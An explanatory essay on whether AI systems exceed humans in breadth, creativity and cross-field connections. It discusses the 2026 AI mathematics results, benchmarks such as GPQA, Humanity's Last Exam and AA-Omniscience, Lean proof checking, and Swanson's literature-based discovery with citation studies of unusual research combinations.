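# Whether AI systems can be broader and more creative than humans, and see connections that humans cannot

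## What the question asks

The question is whether artificial intelligence can be broader and more creative than people, and see connections that people cannot. It falls within computer science, psychology and the philosophy of science, and mostly concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies train these models on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so one model can draw on medicine, law, number theory and thousands of other subjects. Optimists expect such a model to notice what specialists in a single field have missed. Sceptics doubt that this breadth enables it to have ideas of its own.

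By early December 2026, the two sides had major results to argue over. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that since May, OpenAI had resolved a well-known conjecture in geometry, announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, and released 706 further results at once. It also reports that a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, working with Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Earlier that year, *AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international group of scientists, found that AI systems still failed at tasks as simple as counting objects, according to heise online.

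The question runs together three abilities (breadth, creativity and the finding of connections), and it leaves open which humans the systems have to beat.

### Breadth, creativity and connections

Breadth is the number of fields in which a person or a system answers reliably at a stated level, such as that of a working specialist. The definition needs a level because otherwise someone who knew one fact about each of four hundred subjects would count as broad. A system can have breadth without adding anything new. On 20 November 2025 OpenAI published a paper crediting its model GPT-5 with solving ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *KI-Beweis*, in Spektrum, it soon emerged that the model had searched the web and reproduced attempted solutions that other people had written and almost nobody had noticed. Finding them in a scattered literature took breadth, and that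 is useful to mathematicians.

Creativity is the ability to produce ideas that are new and worth having. The philosopher Margaret Boden divided it into combining familiar ideas, searching within a set of rules and changing the rules. A narrow system can have some of this ability. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof works only on mathematics, in a formal language that a computer can check. Its developers trained it on about 80 million mathematical statements, and it then solved the hardest problem of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which only five of the 609 contestants solved, as the Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo reported in *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025). People may disagree about whether a contest proof is creative, but AlphaProof found this one itself, without needing to relate mathematics to any other discipline.

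A connection is a true and useful relation between ideas that nobody had related before. Suppose one group of papers reports that a compound lowers some substance in the blood, and another group, with different readers, reports that patients with a certain disease have too much of that substance. A program that only lists the terms the two groups share could propose the compound as a treatment, and could be right. It would have found a connection without being broad or creative, since it could not pass an exam in either field and its programmer devised its method. Real cases are more mixed. In late 2025 the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt announced that GPT-5 had solved an open problem using techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry instead of the usual ones. The result was still awaiting peer review when The Decoder covered it in *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem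 without human help*. Both areas belong to the same branch of mathematics, so a single well-read geometer could have made the same connection.

Evidence about one of these abilities is therefore weak evidence about the others. A model could score highly on an exam covering fifty subjects without ever having an original idea, and a person or model could produce an original proof without being able to discuss any other subject.

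### Better than which humans

A claim that AI is better than humans needs a human standard for comparison. Writers use at least three: the average person, the best specialist, and humanity working together over time. AlphaProof's solution to the olympiad problem compares differently with each. Most adults would not know how to begin on the problem, so the program easily beat the average person. Five teenagers solved it, so the program matched the best contestants. The people who set the problem had solved it beforehand, so the program did nothing that humanity could not.

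An AI system can easily know more facts than the average person, but matching that person's everyday competence is surprisingly hard. Researchers call a system's ability uneven when it does very well at some tasks and fails at others that people find easier, as with the miscounted objects. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. If so, the answer will depend on the task even by the lowest of the three standards.

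Machines have been beating the best human specialists at particular tasks for decades. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world's best chess player, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by evaluating 200 million positions a second, as the mathematician Steven Strogatz recalls in Quanta Magazine's *Can Computers Be Mathematicians?* (2022), but it had no breadth. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates expects people to look back on November 2026 as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans "in arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". That claim is still about one field. The best specialist is a poor standard for judging breadth, because specialists are narrow. A system could come second to the leading expert in each of a hundred fields and still be broader than any of them.

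Only the comparison with humanity as a whole bears on connections that people *cannot* see. It sets the system against every specialist and every library, and allows the specialists to consult one another and work for decades. A problem that has stayed open for a century is good evidence that people had not found the answer, which is weaker than evidence that they could not find it. On the day of the Riemann announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a rival proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that several people using AI then found possible problems in it. Whether or not Masullo's proof holds, people were clearly still trying to solve the problem.

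The comparison should also specify whether the AI system works alone or with a person. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he first steered the work towards a promising approach and Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). His example compares a person using an AI system with people working without one, so it does not show what the system would have done alone.

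### How language models learn and work

A language model is a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, engineers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every token that might come next in a stretch of text. The training program then scores the error as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. With natural logarithms, the error is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The model learns facts without anyone typing them in, because weights that yield "Ulaanbaatar" after "the capital of Mongolia is" make its predictions better. Weights that keep track of an argument up to its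 last line also improve its predictions.

A model's weights ordinarily stay fixed after training, but its context changes with each use. The context is the text in front of the model at that moment, which consists of the user's question, any documents or search results, and whatever the model has written so far. Facts in the weights are available at any time but sometimes garbled, like something a person read years ago, while facts in the context are available word for word until the conversation ends. This difference matters when comparing breadth. GPT-5 found the Erdős solutions through a web search, which put them in its context, so a fair comparison with a specialist would let the specialist search the literature too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers are also working on models that form long-term memories and learn continuously from their users,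 which may make the distinction between weights and context less sharp.

Training on prediction alone pulls a model towards what people would have written. Reinforcement learning against a verifier, a procedure that checks whether a proposed answer is right, pulls it towards answers the verifier accepts. *ReSyn* (2026) describes this training. The training program picks a question and has the model write several attempts, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ. The verifier *V* gives each attempt a reward, *r*ᵢ = *V*(*a*ᵢ), which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The program then adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely and attempts like the failures less likely. If three of sixteen attempts succeed, the model moves towards whatever those three had in common, even if no one has ever written it down. If all sixteen fail, there is no success to reinforce.

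Some verifiers are more reliable than others. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes symbolic verifiers, such as answer checkers, software tests and proof checkers, from learned ones, which are models trained to judge, and allows for a mix of the two. According to *VerifyBench* (2025), developers commonly use automatic checking in mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, where the output is well defined. No comparable program can tell whether a new theory in history or biology is deep. This is one reason to expect AI's inventiveness to appear first in mathematics and code, and to be careful about treating success there as a sign of general creativity. Even in mathematics, the checking can be crude. In the set-up described in *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the verifier compares only the final answer with the known one, so a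 bad argument that happens to reach the right answer gets full credit. *VerifyBench* also notes that a rigid checker can reject sound reasoning because the answer is in an unusual form.

The reasoning that precedes a model's answer is also text that the model writes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recounts how researchers found some years ago that prompting a model to write out intermediate steps improved its results on arithmetic and other reasoning tasks, and that sampling several lines of reasoning and taking the most common answer improved them further. The steps help because each one becomes part of the context the model uses to compute the next. Reasoning models now write out such steps routinely, and compare several candidate answers before choosing one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which the same model did substantially better on competition mathematics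 and PhD-level science questions when it had more computing time. What a model can do therefore depends partly on how much computing time its user gives it, and a failure with little time is weak evidence that it would fail with much more.

An agent is a model that runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as running code or searching a database, a program carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model proposes the next action. Many agents can work at once. Anthropic had dozens of Claude agents turn the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form. The agents wrote 13 million lines in eleven days and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, 29,500 of which went into the finished proof. *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, in The Next Web, reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who held a five-year grant for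 the same job, thought we learned nothing about mathematics from the result.

Repeated attempts can also help a system find something new. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, has a language model write many candidate solutions as code, keeps the best tenth, builds the next round on those and repeats the cycle tens of thousands of times. Dong-A Ilbo reported that on 67 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve mostly rediscovered the best known solutions and in some cases improved on them. A system that is wrong nearly every time can still be a useful source of ideas if a verifier can reliably pick out the good ones. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts is about 99.3%. Attempts by one model tend to resemble each other, so the true figure is lower.

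### What a formal proof guarantees

In mathematics, a proof checker is the most reliable way to sort correct proofs from incorrect ones. Published proofs ordinarily skip steps that experts can fill in, but a formal proof must include every step. Mathematicians write formal proofs in languages such as Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created in 2013. Buzzard told Quanta Magazine that Lean "picks up on anything you say that isn't precise". A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and a short list of axioms. The whole proof of 1 + 1 = 2 can be one word, an instruction to work out whether the statement is true, and the same instruction fails on 1 ≠ 1. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another, as Hindustan Times explains in *Why mathematicians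 must rely on machines to check new results*.

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the stated theorem follows from the axioms, but the Lean Language Reference stresses in *Validating a Lean Proof* that the statement may not mean what people take it to mean. Someone who translates a famous problem into Lean carelessly can end up with a valid proof of a different statement. Superinteressante reports in *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that in the autumn of 2026 mathematicians were disputing whether OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result answered the original question, although its logic had passed every check. An author can also leave a gap behind the placeholder word "sorry" or add an extra axiom, but a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem exposes both. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026),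 the volunteers who certified the Riemann proof therefore checked that experts had vetted the wording of the hypothesis, that the code compiled, that the theorem it proved matched that wording exactly, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof.

None of those checks requires anyone to know why the theorem holds, and this was true before AI wrote the proofs. When the mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about a difficult proof of his own, Johan Commelin led a team that verified and even simplified it in Lean "without fully understanding" it, according to slides from Lean (2026). The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must give people insight to deserve the name. By that definition, a checked file that nobody can follow is not yet a proof. Most of the mathematicians involved keep the usual meaning of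 the word and treat understanding as work still to do. Buzzard, for example, said of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", as quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026).

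## Whether AI systems already know more widely than any person

To measure breadth, testers have to establish how many fields a system covers, how hard a question it can answer in each, and how often its answers are right. Reliability matters because an adviser who is wrong half the time is of little use to anyone who cannot tell which answers are wrong.

A large library covers more fields than any language model, often in more depth, but it doesn't know them. It only supplies documents, and a reader still has to find the right ones, understand them and work out what they imply. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, skilled people from outside the field answered 34% of questions correctly, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Guessing would have given 25%, and they could use the web freely and spent over 30 minutes per question on average. People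 who held or were working towards a PhD in the right field answered 65% correctly. Searching the web did little for people without the training to use what they found. A fair test of what a model itself knows should therefore exclude web search.

### Exams in many subjects

For years the standard test of breadth was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic disciplines. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported that by January 2025 the best models scored over 90% on MMLU, so it no longer measured the differences between them.

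GPQA is harder but narrower, with 448 four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The specialists' 65% rises to 74% without the questions they later judged to be flawed. Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, each answered correctly by both experts who tried it and incorrectly by most non-specialists. GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, now lists a top score of 96.3% in its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which leaves only about seven questions on which a model could still improve. The website LLM Reference lists a score of 96.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, from an October 2026 run by the research group Epoch AI.

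Artificial Analysis compares its scores with the specialists' 65%, but that figure comes from all 448 questions. A new specialist would probably do better on Diamond, since its makers selected questions that specialists had got right. But each specialist answered questions only in their own science, while the models answered questions in all three. A physicist who scored 65% in physics and 34% in each of the other two would average about 44%.

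Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), by Phan and colleagues, covers far more subjects. Its 2,500 questions span over a hundred, including law, classical ballet, musicology and marine biology. Nearly 1,000 specialists from 50 countries wrote the questions. One quotes a verse of Psalm 104 in Hebrew and asks which syllables are closed, according to recent research on medieval pronunciation. Another asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

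No single person could do well on such an exam. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) puts human experts' scores at around 90% in their own fields. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) counts 228 physics questions, including those on biophysics and the atmosphere. A physicist who got 90% of these right and guessed on the multiple-choice questions in other subjects would score about 13% overall. Those make up about a quarter of the questions outside physics and have at least five options each, so guessing would add only a hundred or so correct answers. A mathematician would do better because the exam leans towards mathematics, though no one works in every branch of mathematics.

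The models' scores began lower than that and rose quickly. At launch, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%. By February 2026, Live Science reports, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4%, and Artificial Analysis later recorded 55.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The organisers had first tried each question on several leading models and rejected any the models could answer, which left about 13,000 candidates from more than 70,000 attempts. This partly explains the low early scores, since the models of the time would have done better on a random sample of expert questions.

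Many answers in HLE's answer key are doubtful. In the organisers' final audit, expert reviewers disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of them. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* found that 16 of 99 physics questions had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Others had more than one defensible answer. For example, a question about metal fatigue assumes a limit of ten million load cycles, although engineers just as often use one million. A later audit approved the wording and answers of 668 questions, which *ODSA* (2026) used for its tests. A score in the fifties may therefore understate what a model knows, and a score near 100% would be suspicious.

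Good scores in all eight HLE subjects are also weaker evidence of breadth than eight independent results would be. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, gave the exam's text-only multiple-choice questions to 29 models and looked for patterns in which ones each model got right. A single general ability accounted for most of the pattern, and subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variation they analysed. If knowledge of chemistry and knowledge of history were separate abilities, some models would have done unusually well in one and other models in the other. This could be because the exam mostly measures reasoning, or because models that are strong in one subject are strong in all of them.

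### Invented answers

Ordinary exams reward guessing because a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank. Language models tend to guess, and often give an invented answer (a hallucination) as confidently as a true one. When Phan and colleagues asked models how sure they were of their HLE answers, the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy was over 70 percentage points for every model.

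Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, at Artificial Analysis, built a test that penalises wrong answers. It asks 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, each hard enough that, in principle, only a specialist would know the answer. The models have no web search, and their instructions warn them that it is better not to answer than to answer wrongly. With *c* correct answers, *p* partly correct, *i* incorrect and *a* left unanswered, the score is

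100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

A blank paper scores 0, and a model with more wrong answers than right ones scores below that.

In November 2025 only three of the 36 models scored above 0, the score for leaving every question blank. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly, which tied for the highest accuracy. But it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the rest, or about 49% of all the questions, so its score was about −10. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus answered only 36% correctly but had the highest score, 4.8, because it guessed less often.

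The results have improved a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 edition, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon still leads with 54. Its score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answers about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly, or one wrong answer for every thirteen right ones. Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, at 68%, but it is much less reliable. Its score of 46 implies that it answers 22% incorrectly, or about one wrong answer for every three right ones.

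The formula also allows a rough comparison with people. If the 42 topics are of equal size, someone who knew one of them perfectly and left the rest blank would score 2.4. Claude 4.1 Opus scored 4.8 in late 2025, equivalent to perfect knowledge of about two topics. To match Gemini 4 Carbon a year later, one person would need perfect knowledge of about 23. In 2025, invented answers made it doubtful that models' knowledge was reliably broad. Such answers now reduce the models' lead over any one person but don't eliminate it.

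High scores could also come from preparing for the test. According to an article from the University of Sydney (2026), developers tune their models to climb the rankings, which amounts to cramming for an exam. This is a reasonable worry about any published set of questions. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private, and across 86 models the average score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. If models had memorised the public questions, they should have scored higher on them. The comparison cannot rule out that developers trained models on large numbers of similar questions, but a model that learned thousands of specialist facts that way would still know them.

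### How much a model can store

Comparing memory capacity avoids having to choose which questions to ask. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that an adult's long-term memory holds about a billion bits of learned information, where one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question.

Researchers have measured the equivalent for language models in several ways. Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2024) trained models on controlled sets of facts, such as "USA, capital, Washington D.C.", and found that they could store 2 bits per parameter (adjustable weight). *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), by Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, trained models on random data, which has no pattern to learn, so any prediction better than chance must come from memory. As the data grew, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model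 Be to Grok?* (2026) ran a similar experiment with random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

For a model with a trillion parameters, the calculation is

10¹² parameters × 2 bits = 2 × 10¹² bits,

which is 2,000 times Landauer's figure for a person. With 3.6 bits per parameter the ratio is 3,600, and with 0.8 it is 800. These multiples are uncertain. The largest model that Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters, so they assume that the rule still holds for a model nearly 700 times larger. Landauer's figure is also a rough one. Even if a person could store a hundred times more than he thought, however, the model would have at least eight times the capacity.

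Capacity is only an upper limit on what a model knows. Morris and colleagues filled their models with meaningless strings, which took up as much room as useful facts would have. A count of bits does not show whether a model can recall a fact when asked, or combine it with another. It also leaves out most of a person's practical skills. Nor does it show how many facts a model learns from ordinary text, where many of them appear only once or twice. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. By contrast, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and a hundred passes through the data. The two estimates concern different collections, but they show that learning facts can be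 much harder than having room for them.

### Uneven ability

Breadth could also mean the range of a mind's abilities, and by that measure models do much worse. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the versatility (breadth) and proficiency (depth) of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, adapts psychologists' tests for each, and makes each ability worth up to 10 points. A system therefore needs breadth to score in many rows of the table below, and depth to score highly in any one.

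| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

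Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that current systems are narrower than well-educated people overall, though far ahead on some tasks. This is consistent with the exam results, because the general knowledge row covers only what most educated adults have encountered, such as the Big Five personality traits or the goals of the Congress of Vienna. A model scores no higher for also knowing about hummingbird tendons. The zero for storing new memories is more serious, because after a month of working with someone, a model has retained nothing from that work in its weights.

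Critics objected to how the total is calculated. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with 90% for speed and nothing for memory storage would still gain 9 points from those two abilities, and asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new should count as generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the plain average, which lets strength in one ability make up for failure in another. On either view, a model with GPT-5's profile would look less general than 57% suggests. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and its profile is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

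### Skills, local facts and recent events

All of this evidence concerns knowledge that someone can write down. A nurse finding a vein or a joiner judging a piece of wood by its feel knows something that no exam question can capture. HLE comes slightly closer to testing such knowledge, because some contributors based questions on their own experiments, but someone could give the short written answers without being able to do the experiments. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out movement and touch. An ordinary person has a broader range of physical skills than any AI system. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, finds that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, with self-driving cars as a notable exception.

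Models also miss rare facts. Even Claude Fable 5.1 fails to answer about a third of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, though a person would miss far more. A stronger objection is that people know many facts that nobody has published. Everyone knows thousands of things about their own family, street and workplace that a model can know only if someone tells it.

Models also lack knowledge of events after their training, and the tests barely measure this gap. Fewer than 2% of the original AA-Omniscience questions concern facts that first became public in 2025. A model can search the web for newer facts, but it is then relying partly on outside sources, as a person with a search engine would. Its breadth still gives it an advantage when searching. Jackson and colleagues note that a model has to understand a question's acronyms and context to search for the right thing, and the non-specialists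 who took GPQA were weak at this.

### Against each human standard

The best models clearly have more written knowledge in more fields than the average person. They score well above the specialists' average on GPQA, a test on which skilled non-specialists did little better than chance. The average person still has a wider range of abilities and keeps learning every day.

The best specialist may still be ahead in their own field. In mid-2026 the highest AI scores on HLE were in the fifties, compared with roughly 90% for experts answering within their subject, although the faulty questions make both figures imprecise. Specialists also know things from the laboratory or the clinic that have never been published. Outside their field, they soon fall behind. Nobody is known to have had expert knowledge of close to 23 of the AA-Omniscience topics, so the claim that AI knows more widely than any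 one person holds for knowledge that can be written down and tested.

The claim fails when AI systems are compared with humanity as a whole. People already knew the answers to the HLE questions, as they did with AlphaProof's olympiad problem, so a perfect score would show only that one system had matched about a thousand contributors on the questions they chose to ask. To show that a model knew something humanity did not, testers would need questions that nobody has answered yet. One system does hold the knowledge of many specialists, though, whereas people have to find one another and talk to combine what they know.

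## Why combining distant fields produces discoveries

Holding many specialists' knowledge in one place is an advantage only if facts from different fields are sometimes more useful together than separately. Medicine has some well-studied examples, in which two specialties had each published half of an argument and nobody had combined them. Don Swanson of the University of Chicago called this undiscovered public knowledge, and in 1986 he showed how to look for it. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* notes that Swanson was a mathematician and information scientist, not a physician.

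### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

Swanson's first case was Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the blood vessels in the fingers tighten until blood stops flowing. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, he went through the titles of articles on the disease and on fish oil by hand. The Raynaud's articles reported that patients' blood tends to be thick and that their platelets (the cells that form clots) tend to clump too easily. The fish-oil articles reported that EPA, a fatty acid in the oil, makes blood thinner and platelets less likely to clump. Nobody had published the obvious conclusion that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

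This method is now called literature-based discovery. One set of papers links A (fish oil) to B (changes in the blood), another links B to C (Raynaud's disease), and the searcher infers a possible link between A and C. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, add that the two sets should not cite each other, and that other papers should rarely or never cite them together. Otherwise somebody has probably made the connection. Swanson's argument drew on 25 articles about fish oil and 34 about Raynaud's.

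The inference can fail. Thick blood might accompany Raynaud's without making it worse, in which case thinning the blood would not help. Swanson and Smalheiser claim only that the method draws attention to links worth investigating. They also concede that someone may have had the same idea privately, since they could search only published work.

Two years after Swanson's article, researchers at Albany Medical College reported a trial in which 32 patients took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. The researchers exposed patients' hands to cold and timed how long blood kept flowing in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 after six weeks, according to *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without any underlying disease, the researchers could no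 longer bring on an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit.

Swanson wrote to a journal that the trial supported his approach, but the evidence is still limited. A later review, *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009), found only three randomised trials of essential fatty acids for Raynaud's. *Nutritional Strategies to Increase Nitric Oxide Signaling in Raynaud's Phenomenon* says that no complementary therapy for the condition has proven its efficacy. Swanson's hypothesis was new and reasonable, but it hasn't yielded a proven treatment.

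### Magnesium and migraine

In 1988 Swanson proposed that a lack of magnesium contributes to migraine, this time based on eleven indirect links between the two. For example, magnesium can inhibit spreading depression, a wave of suppressed activity that crosses the surface of the brain, and researchers suspected that such waves play a part in migraine. Epilepsy provided another link, because studies had associated it with migraine and researchers used magnesium-deficient rats to model it. Eleven weak links support the hypothesis better than one would, provided they don't all depend on the same mistaken assumption.

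By 1996, Swanson and Smalheiser could cite more than 12 research groups that had found low magnesium in migraine patients or improvement when patients took supplements. Results from controlled trials have been less consistent. *Magnesium and Migraine* describes a 2015 review in which three of four placebo-controlled trials showed some benefit, though the reviewers considered the evidence limited. It also describes a larger 2016 analysis, which found that oral magnesium made attacks less frequent and milder, though some of the trials analyzed gave magnesium together with other substances.

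*Nutritional supplements for migraine prevention* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 trials of various supplements and estimated that magnesium prevents 0.82 attacks a month. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.03 fewer attacks to 0.13 more, so magnesium may not prevent any. It reduced severity by an estimated 3.56 points on a ten-point scale, with an interval from 0.52 to 6.50. Swanson's second prediction has held up better than his first, but after nearly forty years its practical value is still uncertain.

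Swanson and Neil Smalheiser, who worked in paediatrics, later wrote a program called Arrowsmith to speed up the search. It compares the titles of two sets of articles, discards about 5,000 uninformative words and lists the words that remain in both. A person then decides which shared words point to a real argument. In ten years they published seven hypotheses. They found that recognising a meaningful link took a lot of expertise in the subject, and designed the program to assist a human searcher rather than replace one. *EpiphaNet*, which describes a later tool of the same kind, acknowledges that biomedical researchers were slow to take up the approach.

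### Specialists and the number of pairs

The economist Benjamin Jones's theory of the burden of knowledge could explain why doctors had missed these links. As a field grows, newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute anything new. They can study for longer, but only up to a point, so they also specialise in a smaller part of the field. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi et al., 2013), co-written by Jones, reports that over 1.4 million new articles appear each year across 251 fields. Teams can bring specialists together, but somebody has to know which specialists to include.

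Swanson and Smalheiser observed that a specialty tends to split when it becomes too large to follow. The number of specialties therefore grows while each stays about the same size, and the number of possible links between them grows much faster. With *n* ideas, each can pair with *n* − 1 others. This counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2.

Ten ideas can be paired in 45 ways, a hundred in 4,950 and a thousand in 499,500, so ten times as many ideas make about a hundred times as many pairs.

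In 1998 another economist, Martin Weitzman, built a model of economic growth on this arithmetic. In his model, people make new ideas by pairing old ones, and each new idea that works can be paired in turn. If all 45 pairs of the first ten ideas worked, there would be 55 ideas and 1,485 pairs. Eventually there are more possible ideas than people can develop, and from then on growth depends on how many they can develop. Most real pairs are worthless, so the model needs evidence that unusual pairs are valuable often enough to be worth looking for.

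### Unusual combinations in published papers

Uzzi and colleagues looked for that evidence in 17.9 million papers. They took every pair of references in each paper's bibliography and noted which two journals the references came from. With 15,613 journals, about 122 million pairs were possible. They then shuffled the citations at random to see how often each pair of journals would occur by chance, and gave it a score:

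*z* = (observed count − average count by chance) / standard deviation by chance.

A negative score means the pair occurs less often than expected by chance. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

For each paper, the researchers recorded the median score, which measures how conventional its references are overall, and the score at the 10th percentile. They counted a paper as having unusual pairs if its 10th-percentile score was below zero. A hit was a paper in the top 5% for citations after eight years. The table gives the percentage of papers that became hits.

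| References overall | With unusual pairs | Without unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional half | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Less conventional half | 5.33% | 2.05% |

The most successful papers combined a few unusual pairs with mostly conventional work, and only 6.7% of papers had that mixture. Papers with unusual pairs were cited more in both rows of the table, but papers well grounded in familiar work were also cited more. The results therefore support breadth only when it is combined with depth. Teams produced this mixture more often than individuals. Unusual pairs appeared in 49.7% of papers by three or more people, compared with 36.1% of papers by single authors, and the team papers were just as conventional overall.

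Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, asked a slightly different question: which combinations would surprise people who know where a field is heading? They used about 20 million biomedical papers, 541,448 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents. Their model assigns each keyword a probability of belonging to each of several hidden fields, and a measure of its popularity. For keywords *a* and *b*, the number of papers it expects to combine them in the following year is

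*λ* = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) × *r*ₐ*r*ᵦ,

where *a*₁ is the probability that *a* belongs to field 1, and *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ are the two popularities. Two popular keywords from the same field get a high *λ*, and two obscure ones from different fields get a value near zero. The lower the value, the more surprising a paper that combines them. Larger combinations work in the same way, and a second version of the model applies the method to the journals that a paper cites.

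Biomedical papers with the most surprising keywords were twice as likely as a random paper to be hits, meaning papers in the top 10% for their year. Those that cited the most surprising journals were four times as likely. Nearly half of the papers that were highly surprising in both ways were hits, about five times the rate for a random paper.

Shi and Evans also looked at who wrote the surprising papers. Authors with varied careers did somewhat better than average, as did teams from mixed backgrounds. The best predictor was the distance between the authors' usual fields and the journal they published in. Papers by the most distant outsiders were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits. Swanson was this kind of outsider, an information scientist who published in medical journals.

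Other measures of success give different results. Nobel Prize-winning papers in medicine had surprising keywords, but the journals they cited were less surprising than average. Shi and Evans found no significant advantage for outsiders in patents. Larivière, Haustein and Börner (2015), in *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact*, studied 9.2 million interdisciplinary papers and found that 69.9% of the pairings between disciplines were associated with higher citation rates. Yegros-Yegros, Rafols and D’Este (2015), in *Does Interdisciplinary Research Lead to Higher Citation Impact?*, found that papers citing a greater variety of fields were cited more, but that papers were cited less when those fields were far apart or had equal shares of the references. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because a paper that spreads its references evenly over distant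 fields lacks the conventional base that Uzzi and colleagues found in the most successful work.

### What citations cannot prove

Citations measure attention, and researchers cite papers for many reasons other than correctness. A paper that spans two fields also has two sets of potential readers, so it could collect more citations without being any better. The figures also don't establish that unusual combinations cause success. Well-funded laboratories and unusually able people may be more willing to work outside their own field, and might have written hits anyway. Shi and Evans call for experiments to settle whether the combinations themselves cause the success.

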